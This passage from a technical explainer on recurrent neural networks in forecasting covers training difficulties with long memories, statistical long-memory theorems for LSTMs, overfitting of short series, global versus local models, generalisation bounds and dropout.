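The factor n appears because an input from n steps ago has passed through the weight n times. Because the inputs are independent, the variance of each sum is the sum of its squared coefficients:

Var(h_t) = 1 / (1 − a²)

Var(dh_t/da) = Σ_{n≥1} n² a^{2(n−1)} = (1 + a²) / (1 − a²)³

The second variance grows much faster than the first as a approaches 1. The table also gives the highest learning rate at which gradient descent remains stable near the right answer, assuming the unit is learning to copy another unit with the same a and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature of the loss there equals Var(dh_t/da), and the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by that curvature.

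| a | Variance of h_t | Variance of dh_t/da | Highest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 | 0.0076 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 251,000 | 0.000008 |

A learning rate this low suits the steep loss near the correct weight, but it is far too low for the nearly flat loss farther away. When the correct weight is 0.99, the loss falls only from 24.6 at a = 0 to 23.8 at a = 0.5. It then drops to 4.2 at 0.98 and 0 at 0.99, before rising to 184 at 0.999.

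Correlated inputs worsen the problem by making the derivative larger. At a = 0.99, its typical size is about 500 for white noise, compared with 10,000 for the constant input in the earlier example. Sales figures that change slowly from month to month produce a value between the two. Zucchet and Orvieto point out that orthogonal weights may not remove the difficulty either, because the network can remain sensitive to small changes in them.

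### Making long memories easier to train

One remedy is to multiply the input by √(1 − a²), which keeps the variance of h_t at 1. If the program treats this multiplier as a constant when it computes the derivative, the variance of dh_t/da at a = 0.99 falls from 251,000 to about 5,000. Another remedy is to write a as tanh(ω) and train ω. The same step in ω then changes a less as a approaches 1. With both changes, the variance of dh_t/dω is 1 + a², which never exceeds 2. These exact formulas apply to white noise. For correlated inputs, both changes help, but the sensitivity still grows with the length of the memory.

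Both remedies are simplest in a diagonal network, where each unit's recurrent connection leads only to itself. Each weight in a full recurrent matrix typically affects all the eigenvalues, which spreads the sensitivity over the whole matrix, whereas a diagonal network concentrates it in a few weights. This suits Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight and can take small steps for the sensitive weights and larger ones for the rest.

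Zucchet and Orvieto tested this by training linear networks with 64 hidden units to reproduce the output of a random "teacher" network with 10. As the teacher's memory lengthened, networks with a full recurrent matrix did worse. A linear recurrent unit (LRU), which has a diagonal recurrent matrix and uses input normalisation and a similar reparametrisation, did much better with about a tenth as many parameters. When the researchers added the LRU's features to the full network in stages, most of the improvement came from splitting the recurrent matrix into small independent blocks. They measured only training loss, so the experiment tests optimisation, not accuracy on new data.

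Gated networks contain a version of these remedies. In the simplified unit h_t = f h_{t−1} + (1 − f)x_t, with f = σ(b), the factor 1 − f scales the input down as memory lengthens, and the sigmoid makes f change slowly with b when f is near 1. For white-noise input and a constant gate, the variance of dh_t/db is 0.45 times the variance of h_t at f = 0.9 and 0.49 times at f = 0.99. In the ungated unit, the corresponding ratio for the derivative with respect to the recurrent weight rises from 50 to 5,000 as that weight goes from 0.9 to 0.99.

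Zucchet and Orvieto found a similar difference in larger networks given sentences from Wikipedia. As they lengthened the initial memory, the gradients of an ungated diagonal network grew, while those of a GRU with chrono initialisation stayed about the same size. The GRU behaved almost like a diagonal network because the hidden state had little effect on the gates. When they made the connections from the hidden state at least three times as strong, the GRU gradually stopped behaving this way, and the Jacobians eventually exploded. All these measurements come from untrained networks, and training could strengthen those connections. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that gates affect time scales in both the hidden state and the parameters.

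Oscillating memories remain difficult to learn. A linear network can represent a seasonal cycle with a complex eigenvalue, whose angle sets how far the cycle advances at each step. For a yearly cycle in monthly data, the angle is 30 degrees. An error of half a degree puts the cycle off by a month after five years. In a small test, Zucchet and Orvieto found that making the loss less sensitive to the angle near the right answer also made the loss flatter elsewhere, and training no longer found the answer.

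### Long memory in the statistician's sense

So far, "long memory" has meant remembering something for many steps. In statistics, it is a property of a stationary series, one whose mean and covariances do not change over time. Let γ(k) be the autocovariance at lag k, the covariance between values k steps apart. The series has short memory if the sum of γ(k) over all lags is positive and finite, and long memory if the sum is infinite.

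In a typical long-memory series, γ(k) falls in proportion to k^{2d−1}, where the memory parameter d lies between 0 and 0.5. This is a power law, which eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The table compares the power law for d = 0.4 with two exponentials.

| Lag | k^(−0.2) | 0.99ᵏ | 0.9ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.00004 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |

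Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, prove that plain recurrent networks and LSTMs generate only short-memory series under certain conditions. In their model, each new value of the series is the network's output plus independent random noise, and the network's only input is the previous value. They exclude outside inputs because these could have long memory of their own and pass it on to the series. The noise must have finite variance and a continuous density that is positive everywhere.

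Their main theorem combines the series and the hidden state into one vector s, and writes M(s) for its next value before the noise. If there are constants a below 1 and b such that

‖M(s)‖ ≤ a‖s‖ + b

for every s, the process is geometrically ergodic. This means that the effect of the starting state on the distribution of later values fades exponentially, which gives the series short memory. A tanh network always meets the condition if its output function is continuous and bounded, because M(s) is then bounded too. An LSTM meets it if its inputs lie between −1 and 1, its output is bounded and its forget gates stay below some fixed value less than 1. (The input range fits poorly with noise that can take any value, unless the network squashes or clips its inputs.)

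For a linear network, the process is geometrically ergodic exactly when the spectral radius of the combined matrix is below 1. Zhao and colleagues also propose a definition for networks with outside inputs, which requires the influence of an input k steps back to fall as a power of k. Neither a linear plain network nor an LSTM with constant gates and its other nonlinear functions removed meets this definition.

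The short-memory limit does not depend on gradient descent. *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting* (2026) shows that an echo state network, whose recurrent weights stay at fixed random values, also generates a short-memory process when its output is fed back as input. Because the limit holds for any weights a network could have, better training cannot remove it. Some models other than neural networks have the same limit. *A Statistical Investigation of Long Memory in Language and Music* (Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui, 2019) includes proofs that finite-state Markov chains and stationary ARMA models, the basis of ARIMA, have short memory.

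### Why finite lags are a different matter

The theorem describes what happens as the lag grows without limit, so it sets no maximum number of steps over which an LSTM can remember. A forget gate of 0.999 meets the condition of staying below 1, but a cell with that gate keeps 90% of its contents after 100 steps. As the table shows, an exponential with a rate of 0.99 is above the power law at lag 12 and close to it at lag 100. Five years of monthly data would not be enough to tell the two apart reliably.

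The theorem also depends on noise. A single tanh neuron with a recurrent weight of 2 can hold a bit forever if nothing disturbs it. Unbounded noise will eventually flip the bit, so the neuron's memory fades, but this may take far longer than any sequence in the data. The LSTM experiments of 1997 had finite lags and bounded inputs, so their success does not conflict with the theorem.

Neural networks can also recognise long memory without generating it. *Parameter Estimation of Long Memory Stochastic Processes with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trained them to estimate the Hurst exponent, a standard measure of long memory, from finite sequences. Their estimates were better than those of several common statistical methods.

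The limit does hurt forecasts when the influence of the past fades slowly. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) derives a lower bound on a recurrent model's forecast error that depends on how close its recurrence is to instability. Approximating a power law more accurately therefore requires a recurrence closer to instability, which is also where Zucchet and Orvieto find that a linear unit becomes hardest to train.

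### Testing trained networks for long memory

Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui estimated the memory parameter d from the slowest fluctuations in a sequence. They found clear long memory in three collections of text and three of music. The average d was 0.16 for the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and above 0.3 for recordings by Miles Davis and Oum Kalthoum.

They then trained an LSTM on the Penn Treebank and gave it two tests. In the first, they fed it white noise, which has d = 0. If the LSTM had learned to create long memory, its hidden states would have had a positive d, but the estimate was −0.0009, indistinguishable from zero. In the second, they fed it noise whose slow fluctuations had been weakened by the amount that an LSTM with the text's long memory would restore. The hidden states should then have had d = 0. The estimate was −0.008, so the LSTM failed this test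 too, though narrowly (p = 0.04). An untrained LSTM's estimate was much further from zero, at −0.062.

The tests used sequences of 65,536 steps and only the 256 slowest frequencies, which correspond to cycles of at least 256 steps. An LSTM that retained information for several dozen steps could therefore fail the white-noise test. The result is good evidence against a power-law memory, but not against memory over the lags that most forecasters need.

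### Adding a power-law memory

Zhao and colleagues also built networks whose memory fades more slowly. Their memory-augmented plain recurrent network (MRNN) has a second hidden state, which receives a weighted sum of past inputs. The weights fall as a power of the lag, at a rate set by a learned parameter, d. The memory-augmented LSTM (MLSTM) applies similar weights to its past cell states in place of the forget gate.

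They compared one-step forecasts on an artificial long-memory series and three real ones: the size of daily movements in the Dow Jones index, daily road traffic, and tree-ring measurements. Each series had about 1,900 to 5,000 values. The table gives the average root mean squared error over 100 random starts (lower is better). The "plain, 100 lags" network received the past 100 values as an additional input, without the power-law weights.

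| Network | Artificial | Dow Jones (×100) | Traffic | Tree rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.162 | 0.2605 | 336.4 | 0.2871 |
| Plain, 100 lags | 1.163 | 0.2521 | 336.3 | 0.2855 |
| MRNN | 1.088 | 0.2487 | 333.7 | 0.2818 |
| LSTM | 1.134 | 0.2492 | 337.6 | 0.2833 |
| MLSTM | 1.149 | 0.2531 | 337.8 | 0.2859 |

The MRNN was significantly better than the plain network on all four series, and better than the LSTM on all but the Dow Jones. The gains on real data were small, at about 1% over the LSTM for traffic. The MLSTM was slightly worse than the ordinary LSTM on every series. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because the MLSTM is hard to train. When they shortened its memory from 100 steps to 25, it improved and beat the LSTM on the artificial and traffic series.

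The differences shrink further if one compares only the best of each network's 100 runs. On traffic, the best plain network had an error of 320.3, the best LSTM 320.8 and the best MRNN 321.0, so the MRNN's lower average error on traffic seems to come from fewer poor runs rather than a more accurate best model. On the artificial series, the best MRNN had an error of 1.021, lower than the best plain network's 1.045.

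Zhao and colleagues cut off the MRNN's weighted sum after 100 lags to make the network practical. The power law stops there, so the network they tested also lacks long memory in the strict sense. Its advantage must come from how it weights the last 100 values, since the plain network, which had access to the same values, did worse on all four series.

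## Why a single short series is easily overfitted

Gates do not prevent a network from overfitting a short series. By making the network easier to train, they can even help it fit chance patterns that will not recur.

### Telling the two failures apart

Poor optimisation leaves the training error high, whereas overfitting gives a low training error but a high error on new data. To tell the two apart, a forecaster needs some idea of what counts as a high or low error for that series.

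Take an artificial series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise, which statisticians call an AR(1) process:

x_t = 0.8 x_{t−1} + ε_t

If the series is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so no one-step forecast can have a root mean squared error below 0.6 in the long run. Always forecasting the mean gives an error of 1, and repeating the last value gives 0.63. The table gives four invented results for this series, with an interpretation of each.

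| Training error | Error on new data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.00 | Training failed, and the network has learned little more than the mean |
| 0.61 | 0.63 | The network is close to the best possible forecast |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | The network has overfitted, since it fits far more closely than the noise allows |
| 0.61 | 1.10 | The series has probably changed |

The noise level of a real series is unknown, but a simple benchmark gives a rough guide. If exponential smoothing fits the training period better than the network, the network has probably failed to train. Another check is to train the network on only five or ten examples. A network with hundreds of weights should fit these almost exactly, and if it cannot, the training procedure is probably at fault.

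Vanishing gradients and overfitting can occur in the same network. The GRU that Fan and colleagues trained only on long gaps had almost no gradient at the early steps but still memorised many of its training examples.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has ten years of monthly sales, or 120 values, and holds out the last 24 for testing, leaving 96 for training. If the input is 12 months and the target is the month after, a moving window yields 96 − 12 = 84 overlapping training pairs.

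A simple recurrent network that reads the window one month at a time, with 32 hidden units and one output, has 32² = 1,024 recurrent weights, 32 input weights and 32 biases, plus 33 parameters in the output layer. A GRU has three sets of these recurrent weights, input weights and biases, and an LSTM has four.

| Network | Recurrent layer | Output layer | Total | Parameters per training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
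| Simple | 1,088 | 33 | 1,121 | 13 |
| GRU | 3,264 | 33 | 3,297 | 39 |
| LSTM | 4,352 | 33 | 4,385 | 52 |

(These counts assume one bias vector per gate. Some software libraries use two.)

For linear regression, we can calculate how extra parameters affect the expected error. Suppose a model with p coefficients can represent the true relationship, and we fit it by least squares to N input-target pairs whose noise is independent with variance σ². The expected squared error is σ²(1 − p/N) on the training data and σ²(1 + p/N) on new targets at the same inputs. The next table uses N = 84 and σ² = 1.

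| Coefficients | Training error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 13 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 42 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 84 | 0 | 2.00 |

With 84 coefficients, the model passes through every training value and so fits all of the noise. Its error on new data is twice that of the true relationship. Even a regression with 13 coefficients (12 lags and a constant) has noticeably higher error on new data when it is fitted to a series this short.

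### Why the parameter count does not settle it

The regression formula no longer applies once the parameters outnumber the training pairs. Many weight settings may then fit the data equally well, so the forecasts depend on which one training reaches. Gradient descent that starts from small weights and stops early may produce a smooth function, even if the network could represent much more erratic ones.

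Many parameters can also be equivalent to a few. If tanh is removed from the simple network in the example, its forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 inputs plus a constant, so its 1,121 parameters amount to at most 13 free numbers. In any of the three networks, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the forecasts unchanged, so up to 32! (about 10³⁵) arrangements of the weights give the same function.

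Conversely, a model with few parameters can be very flexible. The curve sin(ωx) has one parameter, but with a suitable ω it can pass above or below any number of well-placed points in any chosen pattern. The parameter count is a warning that a network may be able to memorise 84 pairs, but only the network's error on new data can show whether it has memorised them in a way that harms its forecasts.

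### Autocorrelation and the effective sample size

Successive values of a series usually resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an independent observation would. For the mean of an AR(1) series with correlation ρ between neighbours, the effective sample size is roughly

T_eff = T × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With T = 96 and ρ = 0.8, this is 96 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 11. The average of the 96 values is therefore about as uncertain as the average of 11 independent ones. A network learning the normal level of sales from this series has much less evidence than 96 independent values would provide.

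The effective sample size depends on what the forecaster wants to estimate. The estimate of ρ has a standard error of about √((1 − 0.8²)/96) = 0.06, compared with 0.10 if the values were independent, so autocorrelation makes ρ easier to learn. Seasonal effects are harder to learn because the 96 months contain only eight Januaries, and one unusual January can strongly affect what the network learns about that month.

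Cutting the series into overlapping windows creates more training pairs but no new observations. If a strike halves sales in one month and each window has 12 input months, that month appears in up to 13 pairs, 12 times as an input and once as a target. The network may learn a response to a dip that occurred only once.

### Changing conditions

A longer history helps only if the old data still resemble the new. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that neural networks used to do poorly in forecasting partly because even a long series may contain too little relevant data if its behaviour has changed. If the firm in the example changed its prices after month 60, only 36 of the 96 training months reflect the new conditions.

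A change in the series can also look like overfitting. Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, fitted ARMA models to the daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. The model for 2015 to 2019 had a root mean squared error of 0.0082 on its training data and 0.0217 on the 2020 data. It had only four lag coefficients and about a thousand days of data, so overfitting can explain little of the increase. The main cause was higher volatility in the pandemic year, when the standard deviation of returns rose from 0.0082 to 0.0216.

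The gap reversed the following year. A model fitted to 2016 to 2020 had an error of 0.0123 in training and only 0.0086 in 2021, because the market had calmed down. Comparing the network with a simple benchmark over the same two periods helps separate overfitting from a change in the series. If both errors rise by the same factor, the series has probably become harder to predict, but if only the network's error rises, overfitting is more likely.

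### Choosing settings on one short validation period

A forecaster can also overfit the validation period when choosing settings. If that period is 12 months long and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the measured mean squared error is √(2/12), or 41%, of the true mean squared error. With 24 months it is still 29%.

Trying many settings makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their validation scores vary independently. The lowest average squared error over 12 months will typically be only about 40% of the true average, by luck. Real settings tend to make similar mistakes in the same months, so the effect is usually smaller. But the best score still tends to understate the true error, so the forecaster needs a separate test period.

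Averaging over several validation periods with a rolling origin makes the result less dependent on one unusual year. On a series of 96 months, however, every month set aside for validation leaves one fewer for training. Setting aside 12 months cuts the number of training pairs in the example from 84 to 72.

### The dispute over the M3 series

The best-known evidence against fitting neural networks to single series comes from Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*. They used 1,045 monthly series of 81 to 126 values from M3, a forecasting competition whose data came mainly from business and economics. They held out the last 18 values of each series, which left 63 to 108 for training, and fitted eight statistical and ten machine learning methods to each series separately.

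The simple recurrent network and the LSTM each had six hidden units and three inputs, and trained for 500 epochs on every series. The table gives results for one-step forecasts, and lower values are better in every column. The training error is a squared error scaled by the mean of the series. Naive 2 repeats the last value after a seasonal adjustment.

| Method | Training error | SMAPE on new data | MASE on new data |
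|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.30 | 7.12% | 0.47 |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19% | 0.47 |
| Naive 2 | 3.66 | 8.58% | 0.56 |
| Feedforward network | 2.11 | 8.39% | 0.55 |
| Simple recurrent network | 1.98 | 9.48% | 0.54 |
| LSTM | 1.84 | 11.67% | 0.72 |

The LSTM had the lowest training error of these six methods and the highest error on new data. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that the machine learning methods fitted noise as if it were pattern. Their ARIMA procedure selected models with the Akaike information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter, but the networks had no comparable safeguard. The fixed limit on training could be too high for some series and too low for others.

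Close fits and poor forecasts did not always go together, though. Nearest-neighbour regression, which forecasts from the most similar past stretches of a series, had a high training error of 3.30 and an SMAPE of 11.49%, almost as bad as the LSTM's. The simple recurrent network also looks better on MASE, where it narrowly beat both the feedforward network and Naive 2.

The design makes the recurrent results harder to interpret. Every unit in the simple network was linear, so if its state restarted with each window, its forecast was a weighted sum of three past values plus a constant, which left only four adjustable numbers and little room for overfitting. Its low training error compared with ARIMA may be due more to the preprocessing, which removed seasonality and trend, than to overfitting. Similar preprocessing cut the feedforward network's training error from 2.80 to 2.11. The LSTM and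 the simple network received the same preprocessing, so comparing them gives stronger evidence that the LSTM overfitted.

The researchers also chose the preprocessing that gave the feedforward network its most accurate forecasts of the 18 test months. This gave the network an advantage it would not have in practice, but its forecasts were still less accurate than those of ARIMA and ETS.

For forecasts up to 18 months ahead, the researchers tested only two types of feedforward network. The standard type had an average SMAPE of 12.29% when it fed each forecast back in as the next input, and 13.49% when it had 18 outputs, one for each month ahead. The best statistical method scored 10.89%. A network with 18 outputs has more weights to learn and fewer complete training pairs to learn them from.

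Makridakis and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to much longer series, on which the methods could train their weights better. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested this in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* with learning curves, which show how the error changes as the training set grows. They cut 90 series to 1,000 values each and increased the training set step by step from 18 observations.

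Statistical methods were more accurate up to 144 observations. With more observations, machine learning became more accurate for one-step forecasts, although the paper shows where this happened only in graphs, without giving a number. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, machine learning only matched the statistical methods.

The two papers are compatible, because all the M3 training sets were in the range where statistical methods were more accurate. The firm in the worked example, with 96 training months, is in that range too. A monthly series would need 83 years to reach 1,000 values, so the right-hand end of the learning curves matters mainly for daily or hourly data. None of the machine learning methods behind the curves was a neural network, so an LSTM might need more or less data to match the statistical methods.

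### Overfitting in LSTMs and GRUs

Gjermëni (2026), in *Overfitting Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a single short series of 173 values, Albania's annual carbon dioxide emissions per person from land-use change from 1850 to 2022. Gjermëni trained 402 networks, combining six designs (an LSTM, a GRU and the four possible two-layer combinations) with 67 layer sizes from 10 to 1,024 units, and measured overfitting as the test error divided by the training error.

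The number of units had no significant effect on its own, though its effect varied between designs. Average ratios for root mean squared error were almost the same for all six designs, at 1.18 to 1.20. For SMAPE, they ranged from 1.01 for a GRU followed by an LSTM to 1.17 for an LSTM followed by a GRU. These results suggest that a much larger network need not overfit more, but the experiment is a weak test of this.

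One problem is that each network received only one past value. Gjermëni used the software library Keras, which by default resets the hidden state to zero for each example. If that default was kept, the recurrent weights multiply zero and have no effect. In an LSTM with 512 units, these weights are 99.6% of the parameters. The forget gate has no effect either, because the cell state it multiplies is also zero. The experiment then compares gated networks that can't use their memory.

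Gjermëni also limited overfitting in every network by using dropout and stopping training after three epochs without improvement on validation data. Each network had one random starting point, and the comparison included no simple recurrent network or statistical benchmark. A network that always forecasts roughly the average can have a ratio near 1, so a low ratio does not imply a good forecast.

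The ratio also depends on the error measure. One of Gjermëni's four measures divides the mean absolute error by the range of the data, and its average ratio is about 1.24 times the MASE ratio for all six designs. Since this factor does not vary with the network, it must come from how the two measures scale the training and test periods.

Berger's networks had more data and trained for longer. Each simulated series had 1,024 days for training and validation, and 256 for testing. The simulation combined autocorrelation with volatility clustering, the tendency of large movements to follow large movements. Berger tried simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs with one to four layers and up to 100 units per layer.

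Going from one layer to four reduced the LSTM's lowest training error from 0.289 to 0.207. The error on new data rose from 0.305 to 0.317 according to the paper's text, while a table gives 0.393 for the four-layer network with the best training fit. GRUs followed the same pattern. The extra layers evidently helped the networks fit the training period without helping them forecast.

Berger recommends a simple network with one layer, which had an error of 0.230 in training and 0.253 on new data. The comparable one-layer LSTM had an error of about 0.31 on both. The simple network shows that a much lower training error was possible, and the LSTM's remaining errors were autocorrelated, so it had missed a predictable pattern. The one-layer LSTM therefore failed to train properly by the diagnostic above, whereas the four-layer LSTM overfitted.

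Berger's grid contained 9,120 combinations of network type, size, batch size and training length, before counting different dropout rates. The paper picks out "balanced" networks by their errors in both the training and test periods. Because the test errors helped determine which networks were chosen, they are probably too low.

### Learning from many series

A forecaster cannot easily get more history for a short series, but a retailer may have thousands of similar series. A local model learns from one series, while a global model learns one set of weights from all of them. With 1,000 products and 84 training pairs for each, a global model has 84,000 pairs to learn from.

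Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, explain the advantage with a standard bound from learning theory. Suppose a method chooses from a finite set of |H| functions, and errors lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_out < E_in + √( (log|H| + log(2/δ)) / (2N) )

where E_in is the training error, E_out is the expected error on new data and N is the effective sample size. A larger choice of functions loosens the bound, because one of them is more likely to fit the training data by luck. More data tighten it.

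For K independent series, the sample size becomes NK. If a local method chooses from |H| functions for each series, it has |H|^K possible combinations, so the log|H| term in the bound becomes K log|H|. This K cancels the K in NK, so extra series barely tighten the bound. A global method chooses one function for the whole set, so its complexity stays fixed while its sample grows.

On a computer, each parameter can take only a finite number of values, so log|H| is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The GRU in the worked example has 3,297 parameters. By this measure, it is as complex as 1,099 exponential smoothing models with three parameters each. If the set contains more than 1,099 series, one global GRU is less complex than a separate exponential smoothing model for each series.

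The bound is useful only for comparisons like this. With 64-bit parameters and N = 96, it would add about 28 to the error of a GRU trained on one series, although the error cannot exceed 1. Montero-Manso and Hyndman call the comparison a heuristic because a better bound does not guarantee better forecasts.

In their experiments on 617 monthly series from M1, an older forecasting competition, a global linear model with 25 lags was more accurate than the local benchmarks. It had 25 parameters, while the separate ARIMA models for each series had about 1,600 in total. A local model with 40 lags would need at least 80 values from one series to be fitted by least squares, and realistically many more.

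Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compared training and test errors on four collections of series. The local models tended to fit the training data better, but their errors rose more on new data. The global linear model had the smallest gap between training and test errors, and even a five-layer global feedforward network had a smaller gap than the local models. This suggests that the local models did worse mainly because they overfitted, not because they were too simple for the data.

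The theory assumes that the series are independent, which sales series often are not. If every pair among K series has a correlation of c, their average is about as informative as the average of K/(1 + (K − 1)c) independent series. For 100 series with a correlation of 0.3, that is only about three. Similarly, data on a thousand products that all went through the same recession provide evidence about only that recession.

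The benefit of pooling is also an average over the whole set of series, so some individual forecasts can get worse even when the average improves. For any one series, a local model chosen from the same set of functions can fit the training data at least as well, so its bound is at least as good.

### When unrelated series spoil the global model

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a global model can, in principle, produce the same forecasts as any collection of local models, even for unrelated series. The proof assumes the model reads each series in full, so it can tell them apart and treat each differently. A model with a short input window may not be able to distinguish them.

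For example, suppose two products both sold 100, 110 and 120 units in the last three months, but one is growing steadily and the other has just reached its seasonal peak. A global model given only those three values must forecast the same sales for both. A longer window can reveal the difference. On the M1 data, the global linear model's accuracy improved by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 months to 13.

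The hardest test combined all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, which range from hourly to yearly data. The shortest series limited the models to 12 lags. The global linear model and the global feedforward network both lost to the three local methods. Training a separate global network for each data frequency was enough to beat two of the local methods. A single network that also received the frequency and other features of each series as inputs beat all three.

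Unrelated series tend to cause underfitting, whereas a short series tends to cause overfitting. A global model that is too simple for a mixed set can't fit all the patterns, so its training error stays high. On the 1,428 monthly series of M3, the global linear model never came close to the local methods, while a more flexible global network nearly matched them.

Grouping similar series is one remedy, but random groups can also help. Montero-Manso and Hyndman split the monthly M4 series into ten random groups and fitted a linear model to each. These models beat both the single global model and the local methods, even though each had only a tenth of the data. The single model was apparently too simple for the full set, and fitting ten sets of coefficients added flexibility.

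## What gating, dropout and other regularisation do to generalisation

Gates add parameters, so a GRU or LSTM can more easily memorise a short series than a plain network with the same number of hidden units. But gates also make it easy for a network to change its state slowly, which averages out noise. Regularisation, which means changing the training to lower the error on new data, can help either kind of network. Some forms also change how far back the error signal reaches.

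### A gated unit as exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing keeps an estimate ℓ_t of a series' current level and moves it part of the way towards each new value:

ℓ_t = (1 − α) ℓ_{t−1} + α x_t

The latest level is the forecast for every future step. The GRU's update is

h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) h̃_t

The GRU state update is identical to simple exponential smoothing if the update gate z_t stays constant at 1 − α and the candidate h̃_t is the current value x_t. With α = 0.2 and a starting level of 100, new values of 110, 90 and 105 move the level to 102, then 99.6, then 100.7.

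A real GRU can approximate this as closely as we like, even though it computes its candidate with tanh. Setting the gate's weights to zero and its bias to 1.39 keeps z at 0.8. If the candidate does not depend on the old state and has an input weight of 0.01, it is almost exactly 0.01x_t, because tanh is nearly linear around zero. An output weight of 100 then restores the scale.

Smoothing reduces the effect of noise. If each value is a fixed level plus independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the smoothed level has a variance of σ²(1 − z)/(1 + z), which is 11% of σ² for z = 0.8 and 5% for z = 0.9. Smoothing also slows the response to changes in the underlying level.

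A plain unit with a recurrent weight of 0.8 and an input weight of 0.002 can also smooth its input, so a network can represent smoothing without gates. Gates mainly change where training starts. With small random weights and zero biases, a GRU's update gate begins near 0.5, so every unit already averages over recent steps, and a positive gate bias lengthens the average. A plain network with small random weights loses nearly all of its previous state at each step, and gradient descent has to learn the recurrent weight of 0.8.

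A trained gate depends on the inputs, so it can make α large when the level jumps and small otherwise. This flexibility also lets it fit one-off events, such as a single strike. Gates therefore don't guarantee better generalisation, as the GRU's poor test result on the folk tunes showed.

It is also unclear whether fewer gates mean less overfitting. In *Pouring Dynamics Estimation Using Gated Recurrent Units*, Zheng (2021) trained networks to estimate the weight of a cup as liquid poured out of it, and suggested that the GRU overfits less than the LSTM because it has two gates instead of three. Zheng's results do not support this. Across eight designs with one to seven layers, the ratio of validation error to training error was higher for the LSTM in four and for the GRU in the other four. The GRU's ratio rose from 1.1 with one layer of 16 units to 2.4 with the largest design, but its validation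 error halved, so a higher ratio can accompany better predictions.

### What generalisation bounds say

Generalisation bounds limit how far a model's error on new data can exceed its training error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use such a bound for global models, and Chen, Li and Zhao (2019) derive similar ones for recurrent networks in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their bounds cover plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and the minimal gated unit, a simplified GRU with a single gate, but not the GRU itself.

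Their proof measures how much a small change in the weights can change the output. If the output changes little, a limited number of sample networks can approximate the whole family, and a smaller family is less able to fit noise. For a tanh network trained to classify m independent sequences, the bound shrinks as 1/√m. The table shows how the bound grows with the sequence length t and with d, which is roughly the number of hidden units when the inputs and outputs are small. The table omits constants and logarithms.

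| Spectral norm of the recurrent matrix W | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | d |
| Exactly 1 | d × t |
| Above 1 | √(d³t) |

When the norm of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1, the bound on generalisation error hardly depends on the sequence length. But the effect of early inputs then fades, and the gradient of a tanh network must vanish. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between generalisation and what the hidden state can represent.

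In the bound for the LSTM, the norm of W gives way to

β = max f + ‖W_c‖ × max i × max o

where W_c is the candidate's recurrent matrix and the maxima are the largest forget-gate, input-gate and output-gate values over all units and steps. Suppose ‖W_c‖ is 2. If the three gates never exceed 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, β is 0.9, whereas a plain network with the same norm would be in the last row of the table. In this sense the gates can tighten the bound.

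The advantage is harder to keep when the network has a long memory. With a forget gate of 0.99, an input gate that reaches only 0.1 and an output gate of 0.5, β is already 1.09. Because β is a maximum over time steps, including those at which the cell writes, closing the input gate at other steps does not lower it. The bound also depends logarithmically on the gates' own recurrent weights. The theorem therefore gives gated networks an advantage mainly when they forget quickly, whereas forecasters adopted them mostly for their long memory.

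All these bounds are very loose. In *Generalization and Risk Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and Ma (2024) calculated the main term of several bounds for plain tanh networks trained on three collections of text. Their own bound was the tightest, but its main term was still between 8.4 and 10.3, for a loss that can't exceed 1. The training sets contained about 23,000 to 93,000 sequences. A term that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, would be 33 times as large with 84 training pairs as with 93,000.

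Older bounds are looser still, because they contain the norm of W raised to the power t. In the network that Chen and colleagues trained, W had a norm of 2.68 and the sequences had 56 steps, so that factor is about 10²⁴. They note that this kind of theory gives pessimistic results because it covers the worst case, in which the inputs may have nothing to do with the answers. The theory also assumes that sequences are independent, but overlapping windows from a single series are dependent. Cheng and colleagues leave the effect of gates on their bound for future work.

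### How dropout works

During training, dropout sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p, so the average stays the same. The pattern of zeros is called a mask. Dropout is normally turned off when the network makes forecasts.

A linear forecast shows why this limits overfitting. If ŷ = Σ w_j x_j and dropout applies to the inputs, the average squared error over all masks is

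(y − Σ w_j x_j)² + (p / (1 − p)) Σ w_j² x_j²

The second term penalises large weights. Suppose two inputs both equal 1 and p is 0.2. A weight of 1 on one input and 0 on the other adds 0.25 to the loss, while a weight of 0.5 on each adds 0.125. Dropout therefore favours forecasts that rely a little on several inputs over those that rely heavily on one.

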